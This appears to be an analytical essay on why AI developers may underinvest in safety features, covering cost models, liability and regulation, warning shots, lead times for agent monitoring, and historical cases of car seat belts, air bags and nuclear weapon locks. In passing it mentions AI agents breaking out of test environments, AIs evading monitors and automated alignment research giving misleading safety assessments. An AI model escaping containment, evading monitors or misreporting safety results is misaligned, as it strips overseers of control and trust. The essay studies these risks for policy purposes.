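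In all of these models, firms see the danger clearly. Fudenberg and Koh's firms hold back because they know how large the risk is. A company that underestimates the risk will race in all of them, for the same reason that it spends too little on safety in the simple model.

### What customers and recruits reward

Developers have a good reason to fix faults that customers notice. If an AI agent deletes a company's files or leaks its secrets, the company may switch to another developer, so features that prevent such faults can pay for themselves. Customers give developers less reason to prevent rare disasters. An AI company's customer gets almost nothing from a safeguard that stops a model from escaping during training, and cannot tell whether the safeguard exists. Car buyers eventually came to want safety, but they were buying protection for themselves and their families. A monitor built to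 catch careless agents might also catch a malicious one, but customers won't pay for the parts that only matter against an AI that is trying to evade the monitor.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and people join the company because of it. Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that after a few such conversations the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. Other companies can also copy the safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

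This mechanism could reward protection against rare disasters, since AI researchers understand those risks and many care about them. Once they join a company, they can also check whether its safeguards are working. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* makes a similar point about employees who bargain with their company, for instance by threatening to quit. These employees can ask for the measures that reduce risk most for a given cost, and can see whether the company delivers them.

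But Amodei gives no figures, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. A recruit choosing between companies also sees mainly what they announce, so the competition is likely to spread policies and published methods faster than thorough coverage of internal use. Amodei also acknowledges that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. In the same essay he asks for laws that would include speed limits on AI development, which suggests he doesn't expect a good example to be enough.

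### Liability and law

Liability makes the developer's loss L larger. Choi and colleagues calculated what share of the harm a single firm should pay for so that it releases its product at the right time. That share should equal the firm's profit as a share of the total benefit, which is its profit plus consumers' benefit. If consumers gain three dollars for every dollar of profit, the firm should pay for a quarter of the harm. Making it pay for all of the harm would leave it too cautious, because it collects only part of the benefit. With two firms, even well-designed liability may fail, since each still gains from being first.

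Liability is also limited for the largest disasters because a company can't pay more than it has. In the spending model, raising the developer's loss tenfold to $200 billion would double its spending to about $920 million and cut the risk substantially, to 0.1%. But a company worth $200 billion loses no more in a $2 trillion disaster than in a $200 billion one, and if a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Liability is much better suited to faults that are common enough for courts to see and whose damage companies can afford to pay for.

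Regulators can avoid this limit by punishing a missing safety feature before anything goes wrong. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. In the model, a company that expected to pay this only after a disaster would spend about $14 million more on safety. But suppose the Commission fined it for spending less than the full $1.38 billion. Spending that much would cost the company about $720 million more than its preferred choice, after allowing for its own lower risk, so it would comply if it thought it had at least an even chance of being fined.

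California's SB 53, passed in 2025, targets rare disasters. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of their models. These are risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. But the law lets developers choose their own safeguards, and the largest fine is $1 million per violation. That matters very little to a company deciding whether to spend hundreds of millions on safety, so the law has to work mostly through embarrassment and what outsiders learn from the published documents.

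This kind of pressure also changes which safety features companies build. Redwood Research argues that a company will try to satisfy whoever is pressuring it, and that regulators and outside assessors have to focus on what they can verify and defend to their own audience. The company may then choose a feature that looks good in an audit over one that would reduce risk more. This is a reason to prefer safeguards that outsiders can test, such as agent monitoring, even if something else would work better for a sincere developer.

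A binding limit on speed would deal with the race itself, but companies that agree on one among themselves may break the law. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that American courts could treat a joint pause as an agreement to restrict output, which antitrust law is meant to prevent. Even companies that would win such a case may not want to risk it. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only released ones, and Felstead suspects fear of regulators may have been the reason. Congress could allow temporary pauses tied to specific dangers, or the antitrust agencies could issue guidance to replace the guidelines they withdrew in December 2024.

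In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its voluntary terms include internal controls and independent audits but no limit on the speed of development. Gan concludes that the accord could lower the risk through better safety work but would leave each lab with as much to gain from going faster as before.

### Whether warning signs set the level of spending

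In the spending model, outside help with safety can replace the developer's own spending without reducing risk. Suppose a charity gives the developer $300 million worth of finished safety work. The developer still wants $460 million worth in total, so it spends only $160 million of its own money, and the risk stays at 1%. The charity has in effect paid for $300 million of something else, perhaps faster AI development.

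Some people concerned about AI risk argued in 2026 that much outside safety work adds little, because AI companies would soon have paid for it anyway. They also argued that safety effort depends on warning signs. An alarming incident makes companies, governments and the public more worried, so they put more effort into safety. Incidents then become rarer, people relax, and the effort falls again. Over time, spending settles at whatever level seems adequate for the warning signs people see. The AI agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 raised that level. But safety work that prevents such incidents also removes the pressure they create, so it may add little in the long run.

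In the model, a warning sign raises the developer's estimate of p₀. Raising it from 1% to 10% increases the developer's spending from zero to $460 million, so incidents could plausibly have a large effect. It is less plausible that companies cut their own work enough to cancel out the effects of outside work completely. The argument for this is theoretical and doesn't include measurements of how much companies cut when outsiders step in. Even if a company would eventually have done the same work, it might have done it a year later, and a year's delay could matter a great deal near crunch time.

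People who make this argument accept some exceptions. Companies have little commercial reason to pay for ambitious research on aligning systems much smarter than people, or for ways to check that countries are keeping to a treaty, and neither does much to hide today's warning signs. Campaigning for new laws is another exception, since it can turn an incident into lasting rules. Making safety cheaper also appears to be an exception under the spending model. If outside researchers doubled k, the developer would cut its spending to about $300 million, but the risk would still fall by half, to 0.5%.

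The process also can't correct itself forever. It would stop working if failures stayed hidden or came too late, as would the plan to fix problems as they appear.

Some go further and welcome warning signs. They suggest that safeguards that contain AI agents should perhaps wait until the agents are nearly dangerous enough to take over, so that the world sees more failures while it can still survive them. This requires knowing when that point is near and how long the safeguards take to put in place, and those who suggest it admit they are unsure of both.

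*The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* objects that it is callous to hope for the disasters one is trying to prevent. It adds that a disaster only works as a warning if people already understand what it would mean, so somebody has to explain the danger beforehand. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that any disaster people survive will probably come from a much weaker AI. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, governments might respond to that threat and do nothing about superintelligence. Covid-19 is a discouraging precedent. By common estimates it caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, and governments still haven't bought much of the protection they could afford against the next pandemic.

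## How early the work has to start

A warning sign may persuade a developer to build a safety feature and still come too late. Let L be the feature's lead time and W the warning time, which runs from the moment the developer takes the danger seriously until it needs the feature. If the developer has a head start of H months, meaning useful work it did before the warning, the feature will be ready only if

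H + W ≥ L.

Suppose agent monitoring takes 12 months to build, switch on everywhere and test, and the warning comes four months before crunch time. To finish by crunch time, the developer must begin eight months before the warning, based only on a forecast.

AI could speed up some of this work. Suppose writing and testing code takes seven of the 12 months, and AI does that part five times as fast. The whole job still takes 5 + 7/5 = 6.4 months, so the developer needs a head start of 2.4 months. Even if AI wrote and tested the code instantly, the other work would take five months, one more than the four available.

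What the developer does first also matters. Suppose AI help arrives only with the warning, and people have to do the steps one at a time but can choose the order. Then 2.4 months of early work on the slow steps is enough to finish on time. A developer that instead spends seven months writing all the code early, without AI, will still finish a month late.

The same AI may shorten the warning by speeding up capability research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* argues that it matters a great deal which areas of research AI automates first. If the warning fell from four months to two, the head start in the example would have to rise from 2.4 months to 4.4.

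Developers also have to guess W, the length of the warning, whereas programmers fixing the year 2000 problem knew their deadline. Suppose a developer needs 12 months to do the work without AI help, and thinks a warning of four months is as likely as one of 12. If it plans for the average, eight months, it will start four months before it expects the warning, and it will have a 50% chance of finishing four months late.

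Some of W may also be spent arguing about whether the warning is real. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, suggests agreeing beforehand on a trigger, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. That would help only if someone could tell promptly when the trigger had been reached, and Anthropic has admitted that it may be late to recognise its own acceleration.

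### What AI can and cannot hurry

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she expects AI to be best at tasks with quick feedback, because those are the easiest to train it on. Developers can quickly see whether code runs, and a person can judge fairly soon whether a plan looks good. But it takes a year to find out whether an AI can manage the thousands of people and robots who carry out the plan.

Most safety features need several kinds of work, and AI will speed up some much more than others:

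| Kind of work | What sets the pace | How much AI could hurry it |
|---|---|---|
| Filters, monitors, software patches | Writing and testing code | A lot |
| Experiments on AI models | Ideas, computing power, running time | Partly |
| Secure hardware, medical stockpiles | Factories and deliveries | Little at first |
| Hiring and staff habits | How fast people learn and change | Little |
| Agreements and laws | Meetings, votes and trust | Little |

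It is harder to say when theoretical research has to start. A hundred AIs can search for the next insight at once, but Cotra pointed out that a deep problem may need three or four insights that each build on the last. Physical work can be slow even in an emergency with plenty of money and expertise. Engineers took 87 days to stop the Deepwater Horizon oil leak in 2010.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the mismatch with a thought experiment in which a century of technological change takes ten years while people think and act no faster. It would be as if everyone in the twentieth century had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have less time to understand each new development and more pressure to act on it. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, thought the American government would have made a much riskier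 choice if it had had only 24 hours to decide.

Fitting AI into the work takes time as well. Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, describes AI systems by how much they speed up research labour. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a fivefold acceleration, for example, as being as useful to an AI company as having its employees work five times faster. Greenblatt's "quite optimistic" scenario has one year with threefold AI and another with tenfold AI, which together provide 13 years' worth of labour. He thought safety work might lose half of the benefit to integration delays, the burden of using the AI safely and the difficulty of speeding up this kind of research, leaving about six extra years' worth.

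Six years' worth of safety work in two years would still be a lot, but the scenario counts only labour. If safety research follows the formula Cotra used for capability research, and safety teams get no more computing power than before, those two years would produce only √3 + √10 ≈ 4.9 years' worth of results, before accounting for any integration delay.

Developers can reduce these delays by starting early. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes automating processes that people have designed from automating research itself, including coming up with ideas. It argues that AI can already take over many of those processes and that researchers can prepare for systems able to do the rest. A safety team that has already used AI to run its tests will know where the AI makes mistakes and will have the software to give it more work.

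The team will still have to check the results. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI researchers could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments without trying to sabotage anything. Much alignment work consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. If people have to do the checking, AI can't shorten it, as with the five months in the example.

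### Cotra's list of preparations

Cotra advised people preparing for crunch time to ask what AI will then be worst at compared with them, and to do the things that inherently take a long time. She gave these examples:

- **Physical infrastructure.** Factories and stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines take a long time to build up, and AI may not be much help with them by the time it is good enough at biology to be dangerous.
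- **Social consensus.** The United States and China might agree to slow AI down and spend much of its labour on protection. Cotra thought it takes years for such an idea to become familiar enough that leaders would think of it in a crisis. AI could help to draft the terms, but people from both countries would probably still have to meet and ratify them.
- **Government use of AI.** Many small rules make it harder for officials than for companies to adopt AI. Cotra feared that regulators would end up with horses and buggies while the companies they regulate have fast cars.
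- **Readiness in other organisations.** Groups working on defences should have people watching for the moment when AI becomes useful to them.

She applied the last point to her employer at the time, Open Philanthropy. Its grants usually began with a fairly junior employee and went through two to four layers of approval. That process would not suit a decision to spend a billion dollars on AI labour within weeks. The price of computing power might also rise sharply during crunch time. A funder could protect itself by owning shares in chip makers, or by buying chips and renting them out until it needed them. It would still need access to the best models, which a company with a large lead might keep to itself.

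A stockpile of masks protects people who may never buy anything from an AI company, and a treaty to slow AI down would limit AI companies' business. So even if developers build their own safeguards in time, governments and donors will have to start these preparations.

Cotra advised the companies to gradually raise the share of AI labour they devote to safety, because it is hard for a large corporation to change course suddenly. The same difficulty could affect their published plans to turn AI labour to safety when crunch time comes.

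### The case for waiting

People who work on a problem later usually understand it better and have better tools. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord called this disadvantage of working early "nearsightedness". He imagined someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. That person might later find that AI was not the main danger, that they had worked on the wrong part of the problem, that new policies would have helped more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

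Ord gave four reasons to do some kinds of work early. Correcting a wrong course helps more the sooner it happens. The benefits of training and better organisation last longer if they start early. Early effort can also recruit people or raise money, and he thought an hour of this might well produce a hundred hours of later work. Finally, some projects have what he called serial depth, meaning that their steps must be done in order, as when the builders of a skyscraper must finish the structure of one storey before they start the next.

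Serial depth is the reason most relevant to safety features, but Ord was least sure of it. The examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. That was a weak reason to hurry in 2014, when the median expert in a survey he cited gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, but it is a strong one if crunch time has already begun at Anthropic. Ord recommended putting more effort into setting a direction and building up resources over the following decade, and more into specific risks after that. The decade ended in 2024, so by his schedule more effort should now go into specific risks.

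Robin Hanson, one of the optimists interviewed in 2019, compared early AI safety work to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*). He thought it made sense to build up a field of research only shortly before anyone needed it. He also worried that the public would come to treat warnings about AI as false alarms and take them less seriously when the danger became acute.

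Hanson returned to the question in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). He wrote that people have usually learned to control systems by knowing in detail how those systems did concrete tasks, and that money invested now will pay for far more analysis later than it would buy today. If an AI that scheduled a firm's taxis stopped sending them to the right places, he argued, the firm would quickly notice and replace it. Liability insurance could deal with much of the harm to bystanders, he added, as it does with cars.

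Hanson made one exception, for the possibility that AI would arrive all at once, with no chance to influence it afterwards. People would then have to prepare early because they couldn't know when it was coming. If it would take two centuries on average but was equally likely to come in any year, the chance of its arriving next year would be 0.5%, which he considered high enough to justify doing something. He thought steady progress was much more likely, and that human-level AI was at least a century away.

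Much of Hanson's case rested on that estimate, and AI has advanced much faster than he expected. His test was whether building a field takes roughly as long as the time left until people need it, and AI safety passes that test in 2026. Developers also have concrete systems to study, so his preference for working on real designs is now a reason to build agent monitoring. That preference is still a good objection to detailed plans for systems very unlike today's. But saving money for later doesn't help with serial depth, because some steps have to happen in order and extra money can't make up for the lost months.

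Expecting AI help can still be a good reason to put off a task. A researcher might finish ten small projects in six months and then have AI agents do a large one in two more, instead of spending seven months on the large one alone. This works when AI can do most of the large project and nobody needs the result until the eight months are up.

### When nobody knows the date

Uncertainty about when AI will arrive can favour early safety work even if a late date is more likely. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares safety work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years with work aimed at AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. Only people already working on safety can prepare for early arrival, so each of them makes more difference to it than to late arrival, which many others will also have time to prepare for.

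His model assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is, so that each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of solving it. An extra year of work is then worth ten times as much on a problem that will receive a tenth of the total effort. The value of work for the soon case, relative to the later case, is

(p_S/p_L) × (n_S/n_L) × (r_L/r_S),

where p is the chance of facing each case, n is how well today's work fits it, and r is the total work it will receive. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt worked, supplied guesses, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product is 3.3, so work for early arrival came out about three times as valuable although they thought early arrival less than a quarter as likely.

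A second model led to the opposite conclusion. In it, work attracts more work and the total keeps growing exponentially, so an early contribution to the later problem has more time to multiply. With the median guesses, work for early arrival was worth only about two thirds as much as work for later arrival. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models, and noted that using another person's guesses could reverse the result.

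The first model fits a safety feature better, because starting to build a monitor doesn't necessarily set off years of growth in monitoring. The same reasoning applies to a developer that might get either four or 12 months' warning. With 12 months, the developer could do the whole job after the warning, so a head start matters only if the warning is short. Preparing for the short warning can therefore be worthwhile even if the long one is more likely.

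Cotton-Barratt also saw why people might avoid such work. If an early danger has a 1% chance of occurring, the preparations will look foolish afterwards in most of the other 99% of cases. A manager who spends a year's budget on a safeguard that turns out to be unnecessary has the same problem.

Later studies also favour preparing for more than one date. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concludes that funders should probably be spending more now. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to tell when AI will transform the world, and that people should jointly plan a portfolio of work that accounts for this uncertainty.

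### What people can leave to later AI

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a practical test for when to put work off. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, searching for new drugs by hand helps only until then, because the AI's discoveries will far outnumber the earlier ones. Delay is a mistake if the danger comes before AI can deal with it, or if the chance to act disappears before then.

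New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and people in power may keep their positions throughout crunch time. Officials and executives may not have time to learn the background once AI research speeds up, so they will rely on what they already know. Early rules can also last for decades. The latest major international agreement on outer space, for example, has been in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

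Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Two countries might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share. Similarly, an AI company may accept a shared limit on development speed while it could still fall behind, but refuse one when it has a clear lead.

Employees may also be able to pressure AI companies only for a limited time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that machine learning researchers will lose most of their influence over these companies once AI automates their research, which would weaken Amodei's Race to the Top. Researchers who want better coverage of internal use should ask for it while companies still compete to hire them.

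### Practice before the dangerous model exists

Technical researchers who define crunch time narrowly, as the period just before a company starts using its first dangerous model, have their own reason to start early. Some of them think that about 90% of the work that matters will happen in that period, because only then can anyone test safeguards on the model they are meant for, and experiments on today's weaker models are poor substitutes. But safety researchers will be very scarce then and delays will do a lot of harm, so months of practice now could be worthwhile if they save days or even hours later.

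Practice could save time by giving researchers an idea of which technique to try first. It also produces reusable software and shows who is good at attacking safeguards and who is better at studying a model's internal workings. The proponents guess that delay might cost a company a billion dollars a day. Six months of practice by 20 researchers, each costing a million dollars a year, would cost $10 million, or as much as about 15 minutes of delay at that rate.

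Critics reply that weak experiments can do harm. People may start crunch time with confident, mistaken beliefs and miss a fatal problem. A perfect reasoner would avoid this by giving poor experiments little weight. Proponents acknowledge the danger. They say junior researchers often trust the exact numbers, but experienced ones know not to. The critics suspect that even experienced researchers misjudge what their experiments measure, so the general lessons they draw could also be wrong.

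This objection applies most to rankings of techniques, since a method that works best on a weak model may fail on a strong one. It applies less to reusable software and trained staff, which would be useful even if every early result proved wrong. Developers could reduce the risk by retesting early rankings on stronger models.

Models about as capable as today's may also be used during crunch time. *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work* mostly accepts that safety research is worth less now than it will be later. But it points out that a company may not be able to confidently trust models much stronger than current ones. The best model it trusts to monitor its agents could then be about as capable as today's. Researchers can already study the weaknesses of such a monitor, though the agents it would watch don't exist yet.

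## Seat belts and air bags in American cars

Seat belts and air bags protect the people who buy them, so they are a favourable test of whether customers will pay for safety. If car buyers won't pay for their own protection, a developer can't expect customers to pay for features that mainly protect strangers.

Car makers also had plenty of warning. Crashes killed about 38,000 people in the United States in 1954 and injured 1.5 million. That December, researchers at Cornell University published a study of crash reports from police and doctors in parts of three states. People thrown out of a car were more than twice as likely to be significantly injured, although many drivers believed being thrown clear would save them. The researchers recommended seat belts and stronger door latches.

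The companies reacted differently, according to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the government's road-safety agency. Ford and Chrysler paid half the cost of Cornell's crash research from 1955 to 1957, while General Motors (GM), the largest maker, refused to contribute. A committee of the industry's trade association, chaired by GM's safety engineer, concluded that it would be unethical to recommend belts until someone had shown that they did more good than harm. Ford and Chrysler rejected that report. Ford had compared 81 crashed cars with belts to 81 similar ones without, and found about 60% fewer injuries in the cars with belts.

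### Ford's "Lifeguard" package

Every 1956 Ford came with stronger door latches, a steering wheel that gave way in a crash and a mirror less likely to scatter broken glass. Padding for the dashboard and sun visors was an option at $16, or $25 with seat belts. Ford considered it too risky to make belts standard. They cost the company about $5 each, but putting five in every car would have cost more than $37.5 million, and buyers might have ignored them. Nash, a smaller maker, had put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that people had used only 1,000 of them.

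Robert McNamara, the Ford vice-president behind the campaign, warned colleagues that the government would soon step in if the industry did nothing. He also needed something to advertise, because Chevrolet had restyled its cars and Ford had barely changed its own. Ford set aside a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget for safety.

Ronan gives the share of buyers who ordered each option, along with Ford's figures for other options in their first year:

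| Option | First year | Share of Ford buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety padding | 1956 | 45% |
| Automatic transmission | 1951 | 25% |
| Seat belts | 1956 | 11–14% |
| Tinted glass | 1952 | 6% |
| Power steering | 1953 | 4% |

The higher figure for belts, one buyer in seven (about 14%), comes from a Ford press release, and the lower one, 11.2%, comes from another count. Both may understate demand, because Ford ran short of belts. Its suppliers had been making about 50 buckles a month for aircraft, and Ford wanted 1,000 a day.

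### How "safety doesn't sell" became a saying

Chevrolet pulled ahead of Ford around the end of 1955. In late January Ford's management ordered its publicists to play down safety, and by late summer the advertisements didn't mention it. People in the industry took this as proof that customers had rejected safety. The Henry Ford museum's page *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* still gives roughly this account, saying that promoting safety did not increase sales and that many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell."

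The sales figures don't support that conclusion. Ford sold 25.5% fewer cars in 1956 than in 1955, but the whole industry sold 26.6% fewer. Ford's market share rose slightly, from 27.6% to 28.4%. Some Ford officials thought the campaign had sold about 200,000 extra cars in a bad year.

Ronan's conclusion that safety was very marketable is too strong. Ford's share rose again in 1957, to 30.4%, after the company had gone back to advertising style and performance. The press release also made belts look better by comparing them with automatic transmissions and power steering, which cost far more. Belts cost about $9 before installation, yet at least six out of seven buyers turned them down. Across the industry, probably only 5% to 7% of people who bought a 1956 car ordered them. Advertising safety did Ford no visible harm, but most cars went without belts because customers could choose not to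 buy them.

Customers who did want belts had trouble choosing good ones. Early in 1956 the testing organisation Consumers Union bought 39 brands, and 26 of them failed its tests. They included belts sold as options for Chevrolets and Pontiacs. Buckles broke and stitching tore, and a buyer could hardly have found these faults in a shop.

Ford's rival GM may also have helped to end the campaign. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote that GM executives had complained to Ford's managers, several of whom used to work for GM, that talk of crashes would put people off driving. Ronan repeats this claim but relies on Nader and other critics of the industry. If they were right, GM feared that safety advertising would hurt every carmaker's sales, including its own.

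### From an option to a legal duty

State laws did more than the Ford campaign to put belts in cars. Wisconsin required front lap belts in new cars in 1961, and about half the states had belt laws by 1964. American makers were fitting belts in the front of all new cars by 1964 or 1965, according to *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane 2015), a study by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which required the government to set vehicle safety standards. The first federal belt rule took effect on January 1, 1968, about 12 years after Ford's campaign.

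Most people didn't wear the belts, so in 1969 the government proposed requiring protection that worked without any action by the driver or passenger. This could be an air bag or an automatic belt, which wraps around people as they close the door.

Engineers built and tested air bags in the early 1960s. GM put them in 1,000 Chevrolets for company staff and corporate fleets in 1973, and then offered them to the public on large Buicks, Cadillacs and Oldsmobiles. It sold 10,281 cars with air bags in model years 1974 and 1975. That was very few for a company that sold millions of cars a year, but only some large models had the option, so the figure is weak evidence of what most buyers wanted. No carmaker offered an air bag in model years 1976 to 1983.

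The rule that would have required them changed repeatedly. In the Supreme Court's opinion on the dispute, *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, Justice White (1983) counted about 60 official notices about the rule. For cars built from August 1973, makers could temporarily fit an "ignition interlock" instead of automatic protection. The interlock stopped the car from starting until people in the front had buckled their belts. Most makers chose this, drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned rules that required it. In 1976 the transportation secretary, William Coleman, suspended the plan for automatic protection. He thought it was technically and economically feasible but expected the public to resist it. His successor, Brock Adams, brought it back in 1977, with a deadline of model year 1984 for all cars.

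The Reagan administration withdrew the rule in 1981, when the car industry was in financial trouble. NHTSA had expected 60% of new cars to have air bags, but carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars. Most of these belts would be easy to detach permanently, so the agency said it could no longer be sure that the rule would save many lives. It estimated that the rule would cost about $1 billion. The carmakers had chosen a way to comply that removed much of the reason for the rule. Redwood Research expects the same problem when AI companies choose safeguards to satisfy a regulator.

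Insurance companies, which pay for many crash injuries, challenged the withdrawal in court, and on June 24, 1983, the Supreme Court ruled it unlawful. All nine justices agreed that the agency should have explained why it didn't simply require air bags. Five also found that the agency had dismissed the benefits of detachable belts too quickly, since a belt that people leave attached keeps working without further effort. The Court sent the matter back to the agency without ordering anyone to fit air bags.

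A 1984 rule required automatic protection, phased in between September 1986 and September 1989. According to a timeline from LSU Law, the requirement would lapse if states with two thirds of the population passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts. Makers could comply with automatic belts instead of air bags, and at first more than 90% of the cars that complied had them. Air bags became compulsory for both front seats in cars built from September 1, 1997, and in light trucks a year later.

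### Why makers began to advertise air bags

By then every new car already had them. The 1984 rule had required carmakers to offer either air bags or automatic belts, so they could no longer save money by fitting neither. Customers soon showed that they preferred air bags. In mid-1988 Chrysler committed to switching to air bags. Its head, Lee Iacocca, had once endorsed the idea that air bags were better suited to executions than to safety, according to ACOEL, an association of environmental lawyers. By 1991 every American carmaker had made driver air bags standard on some popular models.

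Public crash tests also made safety easier to sell. IIHS, an insurer-funded research institute, points out that air bags are invisible until they save a life. Most buyers can't judge such a feature themselves, but they can compare scores. The government began publishing crash-test results in 1979, and NHTSA's *How Vehicle Safety Has Improved Over the Decades* dates the agency's five-star ratings to 1993. The ratings came too late to explain Chrysler's decision, but they gave carmakers a reason to keep competing on safety after meeting the rule.

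### The delay and its results

Air bags became compulsory about 23 years after GM first sold them to the public, and some 35 years after the first working prototypes. The government had originally proposed a deadline of January 1, 1972. Manufacturers needed very little of this time to build air bags into cars, and the rest was spent mostly on deciding whether to require anything. In October 1982 the agency told a court, based on what manufacturers had advised, that they could comply with the withdrawn rule by September 1985, less than three years later.

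Opponents of air bags had some good arguments. In 1974 NHTSA predicted that the bags would cut an unbelted person's risk of death by 32%, and in 1977 it raised the figure to 40%. Dummies had survived frontal crash tests at 35 miles per hour, so the agency assumed that nearly everyone in such crashes would survive. When two analysts reviewed about 800 actual deaths in 1984, they found that air bags probably wouldn't have helped in roughly three quarters of them. Many of the victims had hit the side of the car or been thrown out of it. Kahane puts the actual reduction at 14% for unbelted drivers and 11% for belted ones.

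By January 2009 the agency had confirmed that early air bags had also killed 191 children in fairly slow crashes, including 29 infants in rear-facing seats. Concern about children had been one reason for the early postponements. But for eight model years nobody sold a new car with an air bag, so carmakers learned little about the problem from actual use. Later designs inflated less forcefully, or not at all when a small child was in the seat.

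NHTSA could measure these effects because crashes are so common. For some years many cars had an air bag for the driver but none for the front passenger. In fatal crashes of cars without air bags, 0.932 drivers died for every passenger who did. With an air bag on the driver's side only, the ratio fell to 0.827. Since both people were in the same crash, the speed of the car and the skill of the driver don't distort the comparison, and the reduction in drivers' deaths is

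1 − 0.827/0.932 ≈ 11%.

That calculation used more than 54,000 deaths. A second method gave 13%, and Kahane uses the average, 12%.

To estimate the lives saved by all safety features together, Kahane worked backwards from actual deaths, removing one feature at a time. In one illustration, 1,000 unbelted drivers die in frontal crashes between vehicles in cars of 1960 design. Better steering columns would have cut their risk by 12.1%, belts the remaining risk by 42%, and air bags what was left by 25.3%:

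1,000 × 0.879 × 0.58 × 0.747 ≈ 381 deaths.

The three features save 619 of the 1,000. Applied to the whole country, this method gives 613,501 lives saved from 1960 to 2012. For 2012, the figures are about 15,500 lives saved by belts and about 2,900 by frontal air bags. NHTSA's newer *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that more than 860,000 deaths were prevented from 1968 to 2019.

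Installing seat belts achieved little until people wore them. The number of lives saved by safety features rose from about 4,800 in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988, mainly because states had begun to require people to wear the belts already in their cars. This is also a reason to doubt Ronan's claim that Ford's retreat in 1956 led to 200,000 deaths over ten years. Ronan used Ford's estimate for belts in every vehicle and assumed that people would have worn them.

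Car makers deserve some of the credit. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) separates the features that companies fitted voluntarily from those they fitted because of federal rules. The rules accounted for 63% of the net benefits, leaving a substantial 37% for voluntary action, though a company may fit a feature "voluntarily" because it expects a rule.

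### How far AI resembles cars

The car case is most useful as a guide to AI faults that happen often and hurt the customer, such as an agent deleting files. Companies can count these, customers can complain about them, and testers can publish scores. Even for these faults, the experience of 1956 suggests that only a minority of customers will choose an optional safeguard, and an irritating one can provoke a backlash, as the ignition interlock did. An AI company could avoid the first problem by building the safeguard into every product, as Ford did with its door latches.

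The history of seat belts and air bags is a much weaker guide to rare disasters. NHTSA overestimated the benefit of air bags about threefold, and could correct its estimate because thousands of people died in crashes every year. Nobody could check a safeguard against an AI takeover that way. Such a safeguard would also be awkward to advertise, since a company that promoted its ability to stop its AI from escaping would be telling customers that the AI might escape.

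Car and AI safety features also protect different people. Kahane's estimate of 613,501 lives saved includes only 2,935 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. This partly reflects which features the study covered, but makers and regulators had also put most of their effort into protecting people inside the vehicle. Misuse filters and monitors on internal use mostly prevent harm to others, so car sales are a poor guide to whether customers would pay for these features.

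Outside testing would also be harder to copy. Anyone can buy a car and crash-test it, but an outside tester needs an AI company's permission to test its internal monitoring. Car makers also had decades to change their minds while the danger stayed largely familiar. An AI company that took even the three years car makers asked for in 1982 could miss all of the crunch time Cotra describes.

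## Locks and accident protection in American nuclear weapons

The best argument for expecting developers to build safety features in time is that a disaster would hurt them too. American nuclear weapons are a good test of this argument. The government owned the weapons, paid for their safety features and knew what an explosion would do. An accident would probably have killed its own citizens or those of an ally. The government still took decades to protect all the weapons that needed protection.

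One of the two main safety features is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. This makes the weapon of little use to a rogue soldier or an ally acting alone.

The other, the strong-link/weak-link design, protects against accidents such as fires and plane crashes. A barrier around the parts that set off the weapon keeps out stray electricity. Electricity can get through only by way of switches called strong links, which respond to specific signals that an accident is very unlikely to produce. A weak link is a part that the weapon can't work without and that fails early in a fire, so the weapon should stop working before the heat can damage the strong links.

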